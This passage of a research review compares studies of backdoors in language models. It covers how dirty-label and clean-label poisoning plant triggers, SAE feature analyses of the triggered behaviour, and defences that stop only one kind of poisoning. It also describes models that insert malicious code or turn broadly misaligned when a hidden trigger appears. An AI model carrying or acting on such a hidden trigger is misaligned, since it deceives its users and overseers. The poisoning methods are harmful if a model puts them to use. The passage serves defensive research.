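Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran clean and backdoored models, each with and without the trigger. They used three kinds of trigger (a rare token, an ordinary phrase and a writing style) in three models and three datasets, and poisoned the data in two ways. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples of one class and changes their label to the attacker's target label. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label remains correct.

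They measured how strongly each model preferred the attacker's label to the original one, and split the total change into three parts. With $m$ for this preference,

$$m(F_1) - m(B_0) = \big[m(B_1) - m(B_0)\big] + \big[m(F_0) - m(B_0)\big] + I_m .$$

The last term is the interaction contrast for $m$. For a dirty-label phrase trigger in Gemma 2 9B, the total change of 18.7 consisted of 0.5 from the trigger alone, almost nothing from the poisoned weights alone and 18.2 from the interaction. For the other two kinds of trigger, the interaction accounted for at least 86.6% of the total change. Without the trigger, fine-tuning had therefore moved the model's preference only slightly towards the attacker's label, though it could have moved the activations much further in directions that don't affect that preference.

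Zeng and colleagues then took roughly the 60 SAE features that contributed most and sorted them by when they were active. These are their examples of each type:

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
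| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The last row shows how a list like that of Mahmoud and colleagues could include a feature whose change barely depends on the trigger. On triggered prompts, the weight-modified feature is 7.0 higher in the backdoored model than in the clean one, so it might well make the top ten. But its interaction contrast is only 0.3, because nearly all of the change also appears without the trigger.

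The kind of trigger made surprisingly little difference to the mix of types. The next table gives the average number of interaction features across the six model-dataset combinations for Gemma and Llama.

| Trigger | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 32.3 | 9.7 |
| Phrase | 28.0 | 12.3 |
| Style | 26.8 | 11.8 |

Changing the trigger from a token to a style reduces the number of interaction features by about five under dirty-label poisoning, while changing the poisoning method reduces it by 15 or more. In clean-label backdoors, mixed features were the most common type in all 27 settings, so the backdoor relied more on features that the model also uses normally. This is evidence against a single mechanism for all backdoors, and it implies that comparisons between condition classes need to use the same poisoning method.

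However, these are counts of each type of feature, so a token backdoor and a style backdoor could each have 30 interaction features and share none. *LLM Forensics* likewise distinguishes features by their role, such as detecting the trigger, carrying the conditional state or changing the behaviour. Two backdoors might both have features in all of these roles but use different features for each, in which case a detector for one would not work on the other.

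Zeng and colleagues also found that existing defences tend to work on only one of the two kinds of poisoning. Two defences cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks on Llama to about 16% or 17% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%, and a third did the reverse. This would be good independent evidence for two mechanisms, but the numbers need checking because the paper reports identical undefended success rates for all three models in these comparisons, and the Llama rates don't match those it gives elsewhere.

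### Other comparisons between kinds of condition

Iwahana and colleagues propose using a known backdoor to remove unknown ones, on the theory that they share a mechanism. Their triggers were "BadMagic" and a random string of letters, plus prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. The high cosines they found are between triggers of the same type, so they are little evidence about whether a string and a writing style share a signature. The results also come from a single run.

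A July 2026 preprint compares fixed code comments with changes to the code's structure, such as renaming a variable, as triggers in a code model with 350 million parameters. A model with three comment triggers inserted the right malicious line 89% of the time and a wrong one less than 1% of the time. A model with five structural triggers inserted the right line 29% of the time and a wrong one 23% of the time. Four of the five models that had learned only one structural trigger also reacted to the others 35% to 55% of the time.

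This suggests that a model can learn a vague condition, something like "unusual code", when the trigger is subtle. But some of the structural triggers shared a malicious line, so part of the confusion was unavoidable, and the preprint doesn't report how often the single-trigger models misbehaved on ordinary code. It analyses the weights to some extent but doesn't compare activation signatures, so it is weak evidence about whether the two kinds of trigger have anything in common internally.

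*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons of triggers based on particular words and triggers based on meaning have been limited. It hypothesises that meaning-based triggers have more diffuse representations, which would be harder to remove. Terminology differs between papers, as this one calls fixed tokens "syntactic" triggers, while the July preprint calls its fixed comments "semantic" triggers.

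The contextual cues that Dubiński and colleagues discovered would be a good test of whether the activation change depends on the condition. Cues as different as a fishing trip and a request for a Python string can both bring out broad misalignment. The evidence is behavioural, and nobody appears to have compared the activations.

### Which condition classes each study covers

No published study appears to measure all four condition classes on one scale. The closest ones cover two each.

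| Study | Condition classes | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Trigger tokens, contextual cues | Which SAE features move |
| Zeng and colleagues | Trigger tokens, contextual cues (style) | Types of SAE feature |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Trigger tokens, contextual cues (style) | Activation directions |
| Su and colleagues | Personas behind trigger tokens | Projection onto a persona vector |
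| Nadaf | Personas | Directions and subspaces |
| *LLM Forensics* | Triggers from pretraining | SAE features for two triggers |

The results can't be combined into one comparison, because the studies use different base models, dictionaries and measures. Triggers from pretraining are the hardest to add. The Gaperon models have them, but the other backdoors are in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. One solution would be to install the other three kinds of condition in a Gaperon model. Researchers could also resume pretraining an open model from a saved checkpoint with poisoned text mixed in, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, and build the other backdoors from the resulting model.
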